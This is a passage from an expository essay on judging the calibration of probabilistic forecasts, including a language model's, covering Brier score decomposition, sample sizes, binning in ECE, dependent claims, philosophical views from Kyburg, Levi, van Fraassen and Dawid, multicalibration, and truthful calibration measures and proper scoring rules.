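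In the example, ō is 0.6, so base-rate uncertainty is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The claims in A's two groups came true at rates of 0.9 and 0.3, each 0.3 away from 0.6, so A's discrimination is 0.3² = 0.09. C sorted the claims into the same two groups, so it has the same discrimination. C's miscalibration is 0.5 × 0.09² + 0.5 × 0.10², or about 0.009.

| Forecaster | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Base-rate uncertainty | Brier score |
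|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| C | 0.009 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.159 |

C loses 0.009 through miscalibration and gains 0.09 through discrimination, ten times as much.

Siegert also shows that miscalibration and discrimination are each a difference between the scores of two forecasters. Miscalibration is how far a forecaster's score falls when we replace each number they used with the share of claims at that number that came true. For C, this turns 0.99 into 0.9 and 0.2 into 0.3, which are A's forecasts, so C's miscalibration is 0.159 − 0.15 = 0.009. Discrimination is how much lower the corrected forecasts score than those of someone who always states the base rate. B always states the base rate, so discrimination here is 0.24 − 0.15 = 0.09. Base-rate uncertainty is B's score, 0.24.

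This is why the weather researchers Zhu and Ebert treat the two faults differently. A statistical correction can always repair reliability, but it can't improve resolution. Anyone who has C's record can convert C's numbers into A's, but B's record doesn't allow this because B gave all 100 claims the same probability. The correction uses results that C didn't have when forecasting, so it will help with new claims only if C keeps making the same errors.

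### How many claims it takes

A match between a stated probability and a frequency is partly luck. If n claims are independent and each has a probability p of being true, the share that prove true typically differs from p by about one *standard error*:

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends publishing the standard error beside a language model's test score. For 100 claims at 70%, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or 4.6 percentage points. About 95% of the time, the share of true claims will be within roughly two standard errors of 70%, between 61% and 79%. Halving the error takes four times as many claims. A's perfect match on 50 claims at 90% is therefore weaker evidence of calibration than it looks. The standard error there is 4.2 points, and a forecaster who should have said 85% could easily have had the same 45 successes.

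The standard error is smaller near 0 or 1, at 1 percentage point for 100 claims at 99%, but smaller differences also matter there. For example, a betting ticket that pays $1 if the claim is false should cost 1 cent when the claim's probability is 99% and three times as much when it is 97%. The same two-point drop from 70% to 68% raises the price only from 30 cents to 32.

If a forecaster gives 99% to each of 100 claims, we should expect only about one error. If 99% is the right number, there is a 37% chance that all 100 claims are true. If the right number is 97%, that chance is still 5%, so even a perfect run of 100 is hardly enough to rule out 97%.

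With 100 claims at 70%, the error rate is 30%, and the standard error is about 15% of that rate. Measuring an error rate of 1% with the same relative precision takes about 4,200 claims, and measuring a rate of 0.1% takes about 43,000.

It is much easier to show that an extreme forecast is badly wrong. C assigned 0.99 to 50 claims, and five of them were false. If 0.99 had been right, the chance of five or more errors would have been about one in 7,000. C's forecasts of 0.2 were off by slightly more, 10 percentage points instead of 9, but that difference is less than two standard errors and might be bad luck.

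Differences between Brier scores also need error bars. Over these 100 claims, A's lead of 0.09 over B is almost four times its standard error, but its lead of 0.009 over C is only 1.2 times its standard error. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) calculate in *Foresight Arena* that an AI forecaster whose true Brier score is 0.02 better than a prediction market's needs about 350 resolved predictions for an 80% chance of detecting that advantage. An advantage of 0.01 would need about four times as many. *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for such calculations, finds that papers that test language models have largely reported scores without error bars.

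### What bins do to the estimate

A, B and C use so few different numbers that we can compare each number with its frequency. A forecaster who says 71%, 72.5% and 74% will seldom use the same number often enough for this comparison, so we group nearby numbers into bins. This grouping changes the result in two opposite ways.

First, errors inside a bin can cancel. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 71% to each of 50 claims, of which 41 are true, and 79% to each of another 50, of which 34 are true. The frequencies are 82% and 68%, so both stated probabilities are off by 11 percentage points. But if all 100 claims are grouped in a bin from 70% to 80%, the average stated probability is 75% and 75 of the claims are true, so the model appears perfectly calibrated. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, prove that, with unlimited data, binning can never make the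 calibration error look larger than it is. They also show that binning can hide nearly all of a very large error.

The second effect comes from chance, because real data are limited. ECE ignores the direction of each gap, so random gaps add up instead of cancelling, and the average ECE is above zero even when the true error is zero. For example, a perfectly calibrated forecaster who makes ten claims in each bin, at 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95%, will have an ECE of about 0.10 on average, slightly worse than C's 0.095. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) reports that this bias is worst for well-calibrated models and small samples.

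Bins that are too wide therefore hide errors, while bins that are too narrow create apparent ones. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on 1,000 multiple-choice questions and calculated its ECE in several ways from the same answers. The ECE was 0.082 with ten bins of equal width, 0.095 with fifteen and 0.102 with twenty. With ten bins that each held about the same number of answers, it was 0.051. The results varied partly because the model gave one of the same three confidence numbers in more than 80% of its answers, so moving a bin boundary past one of those numbers puts many answers in a different bin. An ECE means little without the number and type of bins, and two models' ECEs are comparable only if they were calculated the same way.

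Calibration curves can also change with the number of bins. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, plotted a set of daily rain forecasts for Niamey, the capital of Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 bins, and the three curves looked drastically different. Their method uses the data to determine the bins. It puts the forecasts in order and merges neighbouring groups whenever the group with the higher forecasts had rain less often, until the share of rainy days never falls as the forecast rises. They also draw a band around the diagonal to show how far a calibrated forecaster's curve could stray by chance. The method assumes that higher forecasts go with higher frequencies, so it would smooth out any real exceptions.

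*ConfidenceBench* uses ten bins of equal width for its ECE but adds a version that smooths the curve and so has no bin boundaries. Binning also affects Murphy's decomposition. Siegert explains that the three parts then describe forecasts in which each probability has been replaced by its bin's average, and they generally don't add up to the Brier score of the original forecasts.

### Claims that depend on one another

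The standard errors above assume that the claims are independent, meaning that learning whether one is true doesn't change the probability of the others. *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules*, a 1985 paper by the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld, gives an example in which this assumption fails completely. A coin has either two heads or two tails, and you have no idea which. Before the first toss, someone asks you for the probability of heads on each of 100 tosses. The reasonable answer is 50% for every toss, but the frequency of heads is certain to be either 0 or 100%. Your answers will differ from the frequency by 50 percentage points, but that doesn't mean you should have answered differently.

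If you could watch each toss before forecasting the next, you would know after the first which coin it was, and you could get the other 99 right. A language model that makes all its forecasts on the same day can't learn from the outcomes in this way. Suppose it gives each of 100 bills a 70% chance of passing, and they will all pass if one party wins the next election and all fail if it loses. The frequency will be either 100% or 0%, and the 100 forecasts will count as only one forecast, about the election.

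Most dependence is weaker than this. If every pair of claims has a correlation of ρ, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 that they always turn out alike, the standard error becomes

√( (p × (1 − p) / n) × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ) )

For 100 independent claims at 70%, the standard error of the fraction that are true is 4.6 percentage points. A correlation of 0.1 between each pair of claims raises it to about 15 points. Adding more claims of the same kind hardly helps, because the standard error stays above 14 points however many there are.

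Dependence can also make a record look better than it should. If a list contains both a claim and its denial, exactly one of them is true. A forecaster who gives 50% to every claim in a hundred such pairs will therefore match the observed frequency exactly, even if the forecaster knows nothing about any of them.

Miller found strong dependence in ordinary tests of language models, which often ask several questions about the same passage of text. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, accounting for this grouping made the standard error about three times as large, so the questions gave only as much precision as about 1,000 independent ones. On a mathematics test that repeats problems in several languages, the standard error almost doubled. These standard errors are for accuracy, but the share of true claims in a calibration test is the same kind of average.

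Miller's correction measures how much the results within each group vary together, and it requires the groups to be independent. Dimitriadis and colleagues warn that their bands also assume that forecasts are independent, or at least interchangeable in de Finetti's sense. Interchangeability isn't enough, since the tosses of Seidenfeld's coin are interchangeable and would still fall far outside the band. If every claim in a list depends on the same election, no formula can correct for that, and the model would have to make forecasts about other subjects too.

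## Why a record over many claims bears on a single claim

Suppose that a language model has given 70% to 2,000 claims that have since resolved, and that 1,400 of them were true. It now gives 70% to the bill. It seems natural to conclude that we should believe to degree 0.7 that the bill will become law. Written out, the inference is:

1. Of the resolved claims to which the model gave 70%, 70% were true.
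2. About the same share of its future 70% claims will be true.
3. The claim about the bill is one of these.
4. We know nothing else about this claim that makes it more or less likely to be true than the others.
5. So we should believe it to degree 0.7.

We generalize from past claims to future ones as we would from any sample. This can fail if the developer updates the model or users start asking different questions. The premise that we know nothing else relevant is harder to satisfy. This is the reference class problem again, with the model's 70% claims as the class. If the single claim is about legislation, and we know that only 60% of the model's 70% claims about legislation came true, the premise is false and the conclusion no longer follows.

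Sometimes it makes sense to adopt another person's probability without knowing their record. Dawid considers an "expert" who started with the same degrees of belief as you and has since seen more evidence. If her probability is all you learn, you should adopt it, because you learn indirectly what her evidence showed. A language model did not start with your degrees of belief, so you need some other reason to defer to it, and a good record might be one.

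Adopting even a genuine expert's probability as your own only works while her number is all you have learned. Suppose you and two experts all start at 50%, and each expert reaches 70% on independent evidence. Each body of evidence multiplies the odds by 7/3, so together they take the odds to 49 to 9, or about 84%, and you would be wrong to stay at 70% just because both experts said it.

### Kyburg and Levi

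The philosophers Henry Kyburg and Isaac Levi long disputed how much we must know, or judge, before we apply a frequency to a single case. Their main example was a Swede named Petersen. Suppose we know that 90% of Swedes are Protestants, and that Petersen is a Swede who lives in Malmö. We also know that either 80% or 95% of Swedes in Malmö are Protestants, but not which.

On Kyburg's view, we should be 90% confident that Petersen is a Protestant. He uses a narrower class instead of a wider one only if what we know about the frequency of Protestants in the narrower class conflicts with the frequency in the wider one. Here they don't conflict, because the wider class's frequency is 90% and we know only that the narrower class's is between 80% and 95%.

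Levi objected that this breaks the usual rule for learning from evidence. Kyburg would have us believe to degree 0.8 if we learned that the Malmö figure was 80%, and to degree 0.95 if we learned that it was 95%. Before we learn the figure, our degree of belief should then be the average of the two, weighted by how likely we think each figure is. With equal weights the average is 0.875. It is 0.9 only if we think 95% is twice as likely as 80%, yet Kyburg's rule gives 0.9 whatever we think. So Levi held that we may use the figure for all Swedes only if we judge that living in Malmö is irrelevant, and that not knowing the Malmö figure is different from making that judgement. Kyburg held that weights not based on statistics should not override a known frequency.

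The same disagreement arises with the model. If we know that about 70% of its 70% claims come true overall, but have no separate figure for legislation, Kyburg would let us use 0.7 for the bill. Levi would first ask whether we think the model does as well on legislation as on other subjects. Kyburg's rule is a reasonable default for someone who has no idea whether it does. But a user who has good grounds to suspect that the model is overconfident about politics should not ignore them merely because nobody has measured its record there.

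### Van Fraassen's frequency justification

Kyburg tried to write down rules that pick the right reference class. Van Fraassen (1983), in *Calibration*, argues that someone who connects probability with frequencies can do without such rules. He distinguishes whether a decision was reasonable from whether it was *vindicated*. If you decide to see a play, the first depends on the reviews you had read, and the second on how good the evening turned out to be. He takes a set of probabilities to be vindicated if it is calibrated. To be reasonable, then, your probabilities must at least not rule out calibration in advance.

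His example is a forecaster in Toronto on a December day. According to the almanac, one day in five has some precipitation, so the forecaster gives precipitation a probability of 1/5. He then sees that it is cold and overcast, and gives snow 1/3. Each figure may be accurate for the class of days it came from. But snow is a kind of precipitation, so it can't be more frequent than precipitation. His probability for snow is 13.3 percentage points higher, so if he gave these two numbers on many days, at least one would differ from the actual frequency by 6.7 points or more.

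Van Fraassen proves that a set of probabilities could come as close as we like to calibration, over enough similar cases, if and only if it obeys the laws of probability. A frequentist can therefore reach the same conclusion that de Finetti drew from Dutch books.

The proof requires a stricter kind of calibration than the usual one. Suppose that on each of 100 days a forecaster gives 30% to rain, 50% to "rain or snow", and 30% to "rain, snow or hail". It never rains, it snows on 50 days, and it hails on 10 others. Of the 200 claims given 30%, 60 were true, and of the 100 given 50%, 50 were true. The record is perfectly calibrated by the usual standard, even though "rain, snow or hail" cannot be less likely than "rain or snow". To catch this error, van Fraassen compares the probability given to each kind of claim with how often that kind of claim was true.

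He also shows why a forecaster who uses reference classes well will be calibrated. If she sorts days into classes, knows how often it rains in each and always states that frequency, then every day she gives 30% comes from a class with rain on 30% of days. It therefore rains on 30% of those days overall. But a calibrated forecaster may not be using reference classes well. If she gives 30% to every day in two classes of the same size, one with rain on 10% of days and the other with rain on 50%, it still rains on 30% of those days overall.

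Van Fraassen thinks that reason limits our choice of reference classes but doesn't settle it: "Rationality is only bridled irrationality." This seems right, but the limits are wide. A forecaster who gives a bill a 20% chance of passing and one who gives it 70% can both obey the laws of probability, so we need their records to choose between them.

### From single cases to groups

The attempts so far start with a group's frequency and try to derive a probability for one member. Dawid instead starts with a forecaster who has somehow given a probability to each single event, and asks what those probabilities imply about groups of events. The events need not resemble one another, so the same group can include the passage of a bill, a merger and a flood.

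In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, Dawid considers a forecaster who makes one forecast a day and learns the result before making the next. A tester chooses which days to count, and may use anything the forecaster knows, but must include or exclude each day before its outcome is known. Dawid proves that if the forecaster's degrees of belief are *coherent*, meaning that they obey the laws of probability, then the forecaster must be certain that the difference between the average forecast on the counted days and the share of those days on which the event happened will shrink to zero as the number of counted days grows.

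Bets make it easier to see why. Suppose that on every test day the tester buys a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, at a price equal to the forecast. The gain on each ticket is the outcome, 1 or 0, minus the forecast. The average gain is therefore exactly the share of rainy days minus the average forecast. The forecaster regards every one of these purchases as fair, whatever has happened before, so in the forecaster's eyes the gains average zero and are uncorrelated. No single gain has a standard deviation above 50 cents, so the average over n tickets has a standard deviation of at most

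1 / (2√n)

dollars. That is 5 cents for 100 tickets and half a cent for 10,000. If the test days show a large, lasting gap between forecasts and frequencies, the tester has found a winning betting system that the forecaster was sure did not exist.

Feedback on earlier outcomes is essential here, because without it a coherent forecaster can be poorly calibrated, as in Seidenfeld's coin example. For forecasts without feedback, Dawid requires instead that learning the outcome of one case would not change the forecaster's probability for any other.

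A failed test discredits the forecasts without any comparison to "true" probabilities. Dawid (2004), in *Probability, Causality and the Empirical World*, presents this as a combination of de Finetti's and Popper's ideas. The probabilities are personal, as de Finetti held, and exist only in our theories. Yet they imply that some events are sure to happen. If one of them doesn't happen, we should reject the probabilities, as Popper would reject any refuted theory, though passing a test does not prove them correct.

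The result implies that a forecaster cannot adjust future predictions to correct for past miscalibration without giving up coherence (Oakes, 1985). Suppose that each day a forecaster names a temperature that they think the actual temperature is equally likely to exceed or fall short of, and 80% of the actual temperatures turn out higher. A coherent forecaster cannot raise the next forecast to compensate, because they were certain that this pattern could not go on and had already taken all past results into account in each forecast. Dawid wrote that this problem shook his confidence in coherence as a universal standard, since no realistic forecaster is certain of being calibrated.

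Users of a language model do not have this problem. Dawid remarks that the dilemma would be harmless for a constructed statistical system, because people trust such a system only tentatively and change it when it stops working. If the model's 70% claims come true 60% of the time, a user can give the next one a probability of 60% without being incoherent, because the 70% was not the user's own degree of belief.

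In a comment printed with Dawid's paper, the statistician Joseph Kadane asked which finite series of events should persuade a forecaster that something is wrong, since no finite series settles what happens in the long run. Dawid's suggestion, which follows Cournot's principle, was to choose in advance an event to which the forecasts give a probability near zero, such as a large gap between the forecast probabilities and the observed frequencies over many days, and to doubt the forecasts if it occurs.

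### Four levels of calibration

A passed test is stronger or weaker evidence depending on which sets of days the tester may use. Dawid distinguishes four levels and illustrates them with a forecaster who always says 50% in a place where it rains every other day.

*Overall calibration* compares the average forecast for all days with the share of those days that were rainy. Both are 50%, so the forecaster passes. A rival who always says 0% or 100% and is always right also passes.

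*Probability calibration* makes the comparison separately for each stated probability, as the calibration curve does. Separating them changes nothing here, because the forecaster always states the same probability.

*Subset calibration* also tests calibration on any set of days that the tester picks without looking at the weather or the forecaster's information, such as every odd-numbered day. If it rains on all the odd days, the forecaster who says 50% now fails, while the rival with the crystal ball still passes.

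*Information-based calibration* also lets the tester use everything the forecaster knew at the time, but nothing else. For instance, the tester could pick the Tuesdays that followed two rainy days. Suppose the weather tends to persist rather than alternate, so that each day has an 80% chance of being like the day before. In the long run it rains on half of all days, and on half of any set of days fixed in advance, so a forecaster who always says 50% passes the subset test. But it rains on 80% of the days that follow a rainy one, so the forecaster, who knew the previous day's weather, should have used it.

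| Level | Days compared | Always 50%, alternating weather | Always 50%, persistent weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | All days | Passes | Passes |
| Probability | Days with the same forecast | Passes | Passes |
| Subset | Days fixed in advance | Fails | Passes |
| Information-based | Days picked with the forecaster's information | Fails | Fails |

A coherent forecaster who uses all the available information is certain of passing at every level, so failing at any level counts against the forecasts. Published calibration results for a language model usually go only as far as the second level. They don't show whether claims the model gives a 70% probability come true less often when, for example, a bill's sponsor is in the minority, even though the model could have taken that into account.

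### When two forecasters must agree

A forecaster's *information base* is the information it may use for each forecast. Dawid (1985), in *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability*, shows that if two forecasters use the same information base and both pass every information-based test, their forecasts must converge in the long run.

Suppose that one forecaster's probability exceeded the other's by at least 10 points on infinitely many days. Both sets of forecasts come from the shared information, so a tester could pick out those days in advance. On those days the two average forecasts would also differ by at least 10 points, so the share of rainy days could not match both, and at least one forecaster would fail.

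Any two sets of forecasts that pass all the tests must eventually agree. This comes close to giving single events an objective probability without repeated trials, but it has several limits.

The agreement is only asymptotic, meaning it holds as the number of forecasts grows without end. Changing the forecasts for any finite number of cases would leave the long-run frequencies the same. Dawid accepts that the theorem therefore doesn't attach a definite probability to any one case, including our bill. The theorem also depends on how we arrange the cases into a single sequence, and different arrangements could impose conflicting demands.

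The agreed values also depend on what the forecaster knows. Suppose one forecaster knows only how far each bill has got, and a second also knows who supports it. The second might split the bills that the first puts at 40% into two equal groups, one at 10% and the other at 70%. Both forecasters can be calibrated, since 10% and 70% average to 40%. In a fully determined world, someone who knew everything relevant would use only 0% and 100%, but 40% would still be the right answer for the first forecaster. Dawid says we should use the extra information if we have it.

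Finally, the theorem doesn't show how to find the agreed values, which typically no computer program could calculate. No forecasting system can guarantee that it will pass all the tests however events turn out. For any given system, it could rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and stay dry otherwise. A tester who picked the days with forecasts below 50% would then find that it rained on all of them. *Asymptotic Calibration*, by Foster and Vohra, treats forecasting as a game against Nature and concludes that Nature wins if the forecaster can't randomize.

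Dawid concludes that if someone's forecasts have passed a suitable range of finite tests, we might expect them to be close to other forecasts that would pass, and so we can have "some limited confidence" in the next forecast. This is an argument by analogy with the theorem rather than an application of it.

### One case, many groups

Hu objects that each person belongs to many groups, and the objection applies even to a forecaster with an excellent record. A risk score may be calibrated within each race or sex but miscalibrated in other groups that include the same person, and nobody has shown that race or sex is the right way to group that person.

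Hu argues that only a perfect predictor could solve this problem by being calibrated in every group, because for any other predictor we can define a group that contains just the cases it got wrong. For instance, the 600 false claims among the model's 2,000 at 70% form a group in which the frequency of true claims is 0%.

Dawid's tests would exclude that group, because nobody could have picked it out before the results were known. This is fair, since a group we can identify only afterwards doesn't help someone who has to decide about the bill in March. But it answers only part of the objection, because a model that is calibrated over all its claims may still be badly miscalibrated in some of the many groups that can be identified in advance. Dawid's strictest level covers all such groups only with unlimited data.

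*Multicalibration*, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, requires calibration within each of many groups that the developer lists in advance and that may overlap. A typical method is to find a group whose average prediction differs from its average outcome, shift that group's predictions by the difference, and repeat until no large gap remains. The amount of data needed grows only modestly with the number of groups, but each group has to be large enough to measure.

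So multicalibration answers Hu's objection only for the groups on the list. It also doesn't determine a unique probability for each case. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2023) note in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* that two models can both match the data on a large collection of groups and still disagree widely about many individuals.

### Using two models to correct each other

Roth and colleagues show that such a disagreement is itself useful. Suppose models A and B give probabilities for the same 1,000 bills and differ by more than 20 points on 200 of them. A gives the higher probability on 120 of those 200. For these 120 bills, A's average forecast is 70% and B's is 45%, and 60 of the bills, or 50%, become law.

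A is 20 points too high on this group, which is more than four standard errors, while B's gap of 5 points could easily be luck. So the data count strongly against A. We can correct A by subtracting 20 points from its forecasts for these 120 bills. This lowers A's Brier score over all 1,000 bills by

0.12 × 0.20² = 0.0048

Then we compare the corrected A with B and start again. The same method works with other numbers. If two models differ by more than ε on a share α of cases, then one of them gives the higher probability in at least half of those cases. Over that half, their average probabilities differ by more than ε, so at least one model's average misses the true frequency by more than ε/2. This is a version of Dawid's convergence argument that works with finite data.

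Every correction improves a Brier score, and a Brier score can't fall below zero, so the process has to stop. Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025), in *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, give the limit on the number of corrections:

T ≤ (B₁ + B₂) × 16 / (α × ε²)

where B₁ and B₂ are the two starting Brier scores. If both are 0.2, and we want the models to be within 20 points of each other on all but 20% of cases, the limit is 800 corrections. Behzad and colleagues also ran the first tests on real data, with pairs of similarly accurate models on five datasets that include criminal records, credit and census data. The process converged quickly, and the models ended up almost identical in their predictions.

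Models can agree and still be wrong. Roth and colleagues compare two worlds. In one, every day has a 50% chance of rain. In the other, God chose the rainy days at random before time began, so each day's probability is 0% or 100%. Nobody could tell the two worlds apart from a record of rainfall, and two forecasters who both say 50% would find nothing to correct. If a third forecaster could predict the rain better, that would show up in the data, and the others would have to revise their numbers.

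The process may also leave some people out. If two models agree on 99% of cases, Kasey may be in the other 1%, and the agreement on other cases doesn't help him. Roth and colleagues reply that such cases will be rare enough for an institution to give them extra attention, such as review by a panel of experts, or to use whichever forecast favours the person. That policy is sensible, but in proposing it they concede that the data don't yet settle Kasey's probability.

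### Which past answers count for the bill

Suppose that the record of the model's 70% claims looks like this:

| Past claims given 70% | Number | Share true | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All subjects | 2,000 | 70% | 1 point |
| Legislation | 150 | 60% | 4 points |
| This legislature | 12 | 75% | 12.5 points |

The 12 claims about this legislature are most like the bill, but they are too few to tell us much. The choice is mainly between 70% and 60%, and we don't have to pick one. If we think that the true frequencies for different subjects typically lie within about 5 points of 70%, we can treat that spread as a standard deviation and weight the figure for legislation by

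5² / (5² + 4²) = 0.61

which gives 70 − 0.61 × 10, or about 64%. If we think that subjects differ by only about 1 point, the same formula gives about 69%. So the answer depends on how relevant we think the subject is, which is the judgement that Levi wanted people to make. A record from many other subjects would help us make it.

We should also choose the groups before looking at the frequencies. If we check a perfectly calibrated model on 20 unrelated subjects, there is about a 61% chance that at least one frequency will be more than two standard errors off, so someone who searches the record for a subject on which the model did badly will probably find one.

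Past answers count fully only if they came from the same forecaster working with the same kind of information. An answer from an earlier version of the model, or one written with a search tool the model no longer has, is weaker evidence. If the user knows that the committee's chair has promised to block the bill, and that news wasn't in the model's information, the model's past 70% claims are the wrong comparison. The user could add the news to the prompt and ask again, and the relevant record would then be the one for the model's new probability.

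Dawid notes, however, that more detailed information makes it harder to produce forecasts that pass the tests. He suggests that a court assessing a prisoner's risk might deliberately use only a few characteristics, perhaps ones set by law, so that people can check the resulting probabilities.

Which answers are relevant also depends on what the user wants to do. Höltgen (2024) argues in *Practical foundations for probability* that probabilities are useful because they let us predict how many events in a set will happen, and that the sets that matter are those in which the stakes are the same. In his example, a person loses 1 unit by carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 3 by being without one in the rain, so carrying one is better whenever the probability of rain is above 25%. Over 100 days with a 40% forecast, the expected loss is 60 units from always carrying it and 120 from always leaving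 it at home. If it rains on only 20 of those days, the losses are 80 and 60, so the forecast has led to the worse policy.

A company that prepares for every bill to which the model gives more than a 50% chance of passing needs to know how often such bills pass, especially the expensive ones. Good calibration on football matches will not help it. Narrowing the record to these bills is useful, but the narrower record only justifies a policy over many decisions. To apply it to a single bill, the company still has to assume that the bill is not unusual among them.

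A second model can help check that assumption. If it gives the bill only 45%, the most relevant past cases are those where the two models disagreed in the same way. In the example of A and B, half of those bills became law, so without other information we should give this bill a 50% chance of becoming law, even if A's 70% claims as a whole are perfectly calibrated.

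## How a calibrated record can mislead

Seidenfeld imagined a forecaster in Chicago who announces a 20% chance of rain every day. If it rains there on one day in five, the forecaster is perfectly calibrated. But the forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella, because they are the same every day.

Over 1,000 days, a second forecaster says 10% on 800 days, of which 80 are rainy, and 60% on the other 200, of which 120 are rainy. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated. In Höltgen's umbrella example, a person loses 1 unit by carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 3 units by being without one in the rain. Someone who relies on the constant 20% forecast never carries an umbrella, because 20% is below the 25% threshold, and loses 600 units. Someone who relies on the second forecaster loses 240 units on the 10% days and 80 on the 60% days, or 320 in all.

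A miscalibrated forecaster can also be more informative than a calibrated one. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) gives an example in which rainy and dry days alternate. A forecaster who always says 50% is calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.25. A forecaster who says 75% on rainy days and 25% on dry days is off by 25 points every time but has a better Brier score, 0.0625. Anyone who notices the pattern can make these forecasts perfect by changing them to 100% and 0%.

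A forecaster can improve a calibration score by discarding information. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) prove in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* that replacing all of a forecaster's numbers with their average never increases the error on the calibration measures known before theirs, whatever the outcomes. ECE can't increase because averaging puts all the claims in one group, where gaps in opposite directions cancel and no new gaps can appear. Forecaster C, whose ECE on 100 claims was 0.095, could have cut it to 0.005 by saying 59.5% every time.

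### Seidenfeld's two arguments

Seidenfeld argued that aiming for calibration is pointless in the long run and harmful in the short run. The long-run argument starts from Dawid's theorem that a coherent forecaster who learns each outcome before making the next forecast is certain of ending up calibrated. Suppose Ann and Bob are both coherent but give very different probabilities of rain. Each is certain of ending up calibrated, so the aim of being calibrated gives neither of them a reason to change any forecast.

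This seems right as a point about advice to forecasters, but other people, who never shared Bob's certainty, can still learn from his record.

Every real record is finite, and a finite record can give a forecaster a motive to misreport. Suppose it rained on 47 of the 100 days to which a forecaster gave 50%, and she is now certain that it will rain tomorrow. If she says 100%, her 50% group stays 3 percentage points off. If she says 50% and it rains, the frequency in that group rises to 48 out of 101, or 47.5%. After six such days it is 53 out of 106, and the group is perfectly calibrated, but she has said 50% six times when she was certain of rain. Seidenfeld objected that a calibration score rewards her for pretending to ignore her own evidence.

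Her record didn't need repairing. The standard error for 100 claims at 50% is 5 points, so 47 rainy days could easily be chance. *The calibration question* proposes that someone who treats probabilities as personal could well attribute a bad run to luck, but must weigh that explanation against the possibility that they didn't know enough.

*Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a forecaster can always score well on calibration by misreporting. The weather follows a three-day cycle. Rain on the first day depends on a fair coin toss, the second day is always dry and the third is always rainy. An honest forecaster gives the chance of rain as 50%, 0% and 100%. Over 100 cycles, it will rain on about half of the 50% days but seldom on exactly half, so the honest forecaster's calibration error is usually above zero.

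A dishonest forecaster also says 50% on the first day. If it rains, she says 50% again on the second day, which she knows will be dry. If the first day is dry, she says 50% again on the third day, which she knows will be rainy. Each cycle adds one rainy day and one dry day to her 50% group, so her calibration error is zero. Her Brier score is twice the honest forecaster's, 0.167 against 0.083.

A calibration measure is *truthful* if forecasters who know the true probabilities can expect the lowest error by stating them. Haghtalab and colleagues found that existing measures were far from truthful. In *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction*, Gokul, Hu and colleagues (2026) prove that when forecasters learn outcomes as they go, no measure can be exactly truthful while also tending to zero for calibrated forecasts and staying above zero for miscalibrated ones. They also construct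 measures on which the possible gain from misreporting is extremely small.

Hartline and colleagues found an exactly truthful measure for forecasters who give every answer before learning any outcome, as a language model usually does with a battery of questions. To calculate it, one cuts the scale from 0 to 1 at some point, takes the claims on each side of the cut, and squares the difference between the sum of their stated probabilities and the number that were true. One then adds the two squares, divides by the square of the total number of claims, and averages the result over all possible cuts. A base-rate forecaster's error still shrinks to zero as the number of claims grows, as it must on any measure of calibration.

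### Correcting a miscalibrated forecaster

A defender of calibration can reply to Seidenfeld that people act on these numbers, so it matters whether they are right. The statistician Mark Schervish proved that anyone choosing between two options will do at least as well with corrected forecasts as with the originals, whatever the stakes. The correction that turned C's forecasts into A's is one example.

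For example, suppose it rained on 30 of the 100 days when a forecaster gave a 20% chance of rain. Someone who relied on the 20% left the umbrella at home and lost 90 units. With the corrected figure of 30%, they would have carried it and lost 70. Someone who has only the forecast must treat all the 20% days alike. The total loss from either choice therefore depends only on how many of those days were rainy, and the corrected figure gives that share.

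*Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) shows that the difference of 20 units is a calibration score, calculated with a scoring rule that the decision defines. It also proves that if a forecaster's ordinary calibration error is close to zero, losses of this kind are small in every decision with bounded stakes.

But this applies only to users who know nothing beyond the forecast, and it compares forecasters only with corrected versions of themselves. *Calibration is sometimes sufficient for trusting predictions* (2024) makes the first point about human experts who use a model's predictions. A doctor who has examined the patient has other information, so treating the prediction as correct may no longer be best. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) instead compares two predictors directly, whether or not they are calibrated. It measures the largest advantage one has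 over the other in any decision, with payoffs on a common scale.

Seidenfeld replied to Schervish that the correction comes too late. Nobody knows that rain will fall on 30% of the days with a 20% forecast until those days are over, and by then people have already decided whether to carry an umbrella.

Foster and Hart's *Calibeating* partly answers Seidenfeld's objection. They replace each forecast with the frequency of rain on *earlier* days with the same forecast. If a forecaster has said 70% on 50 previous days, of which 20 were rainy, today's 70% becomes 40%. In the long run, this lowers the Brier score by as much as a correction made with hindsight, whatever the weather and the forecasts. But the early corrections rest on very few days, and the guarantee covers only the average over a long series. It doesn't help someone asking about one bill if none of the model's forecasts has resolved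 yet, so I think the objection stands for short records.

### Proper scoring rules

Another response to Seidenfeld is to stop scoring calibration on its own and use a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, which gives forecasters no reason to misreport their beliefs. A rule is *strictly* proper if forecasters expect every answer except their actual degree of belief to score worse. Williams and Pettigrew's example in *Accuracy and Calibration* is someone who is 70% confident and must expect any other number to be less accurate.

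It takes only a few lines to show that the Brier score is strictly proper. Suppose your degree of belief in a claim is q and you state p. The penalty is (1 − p)² if the claim is true and p² if it is false, so you expect a penalty of

q × (1 − p)² + (1 − q) × p² = (p − q)² + q × (1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on the probability you state, and (p − q)² is zero only if p = q. If you think the claim is 70% likely to be true, you expect a penalty of 0.21 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%.

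Some natural-looking scores fail this test. If the penalty were the plain difference between the stated probability and the outcome, someone at 0.7 would expect

0.7 × (1 − p) + 0.3 × p = 0.7 − 0.4 × p

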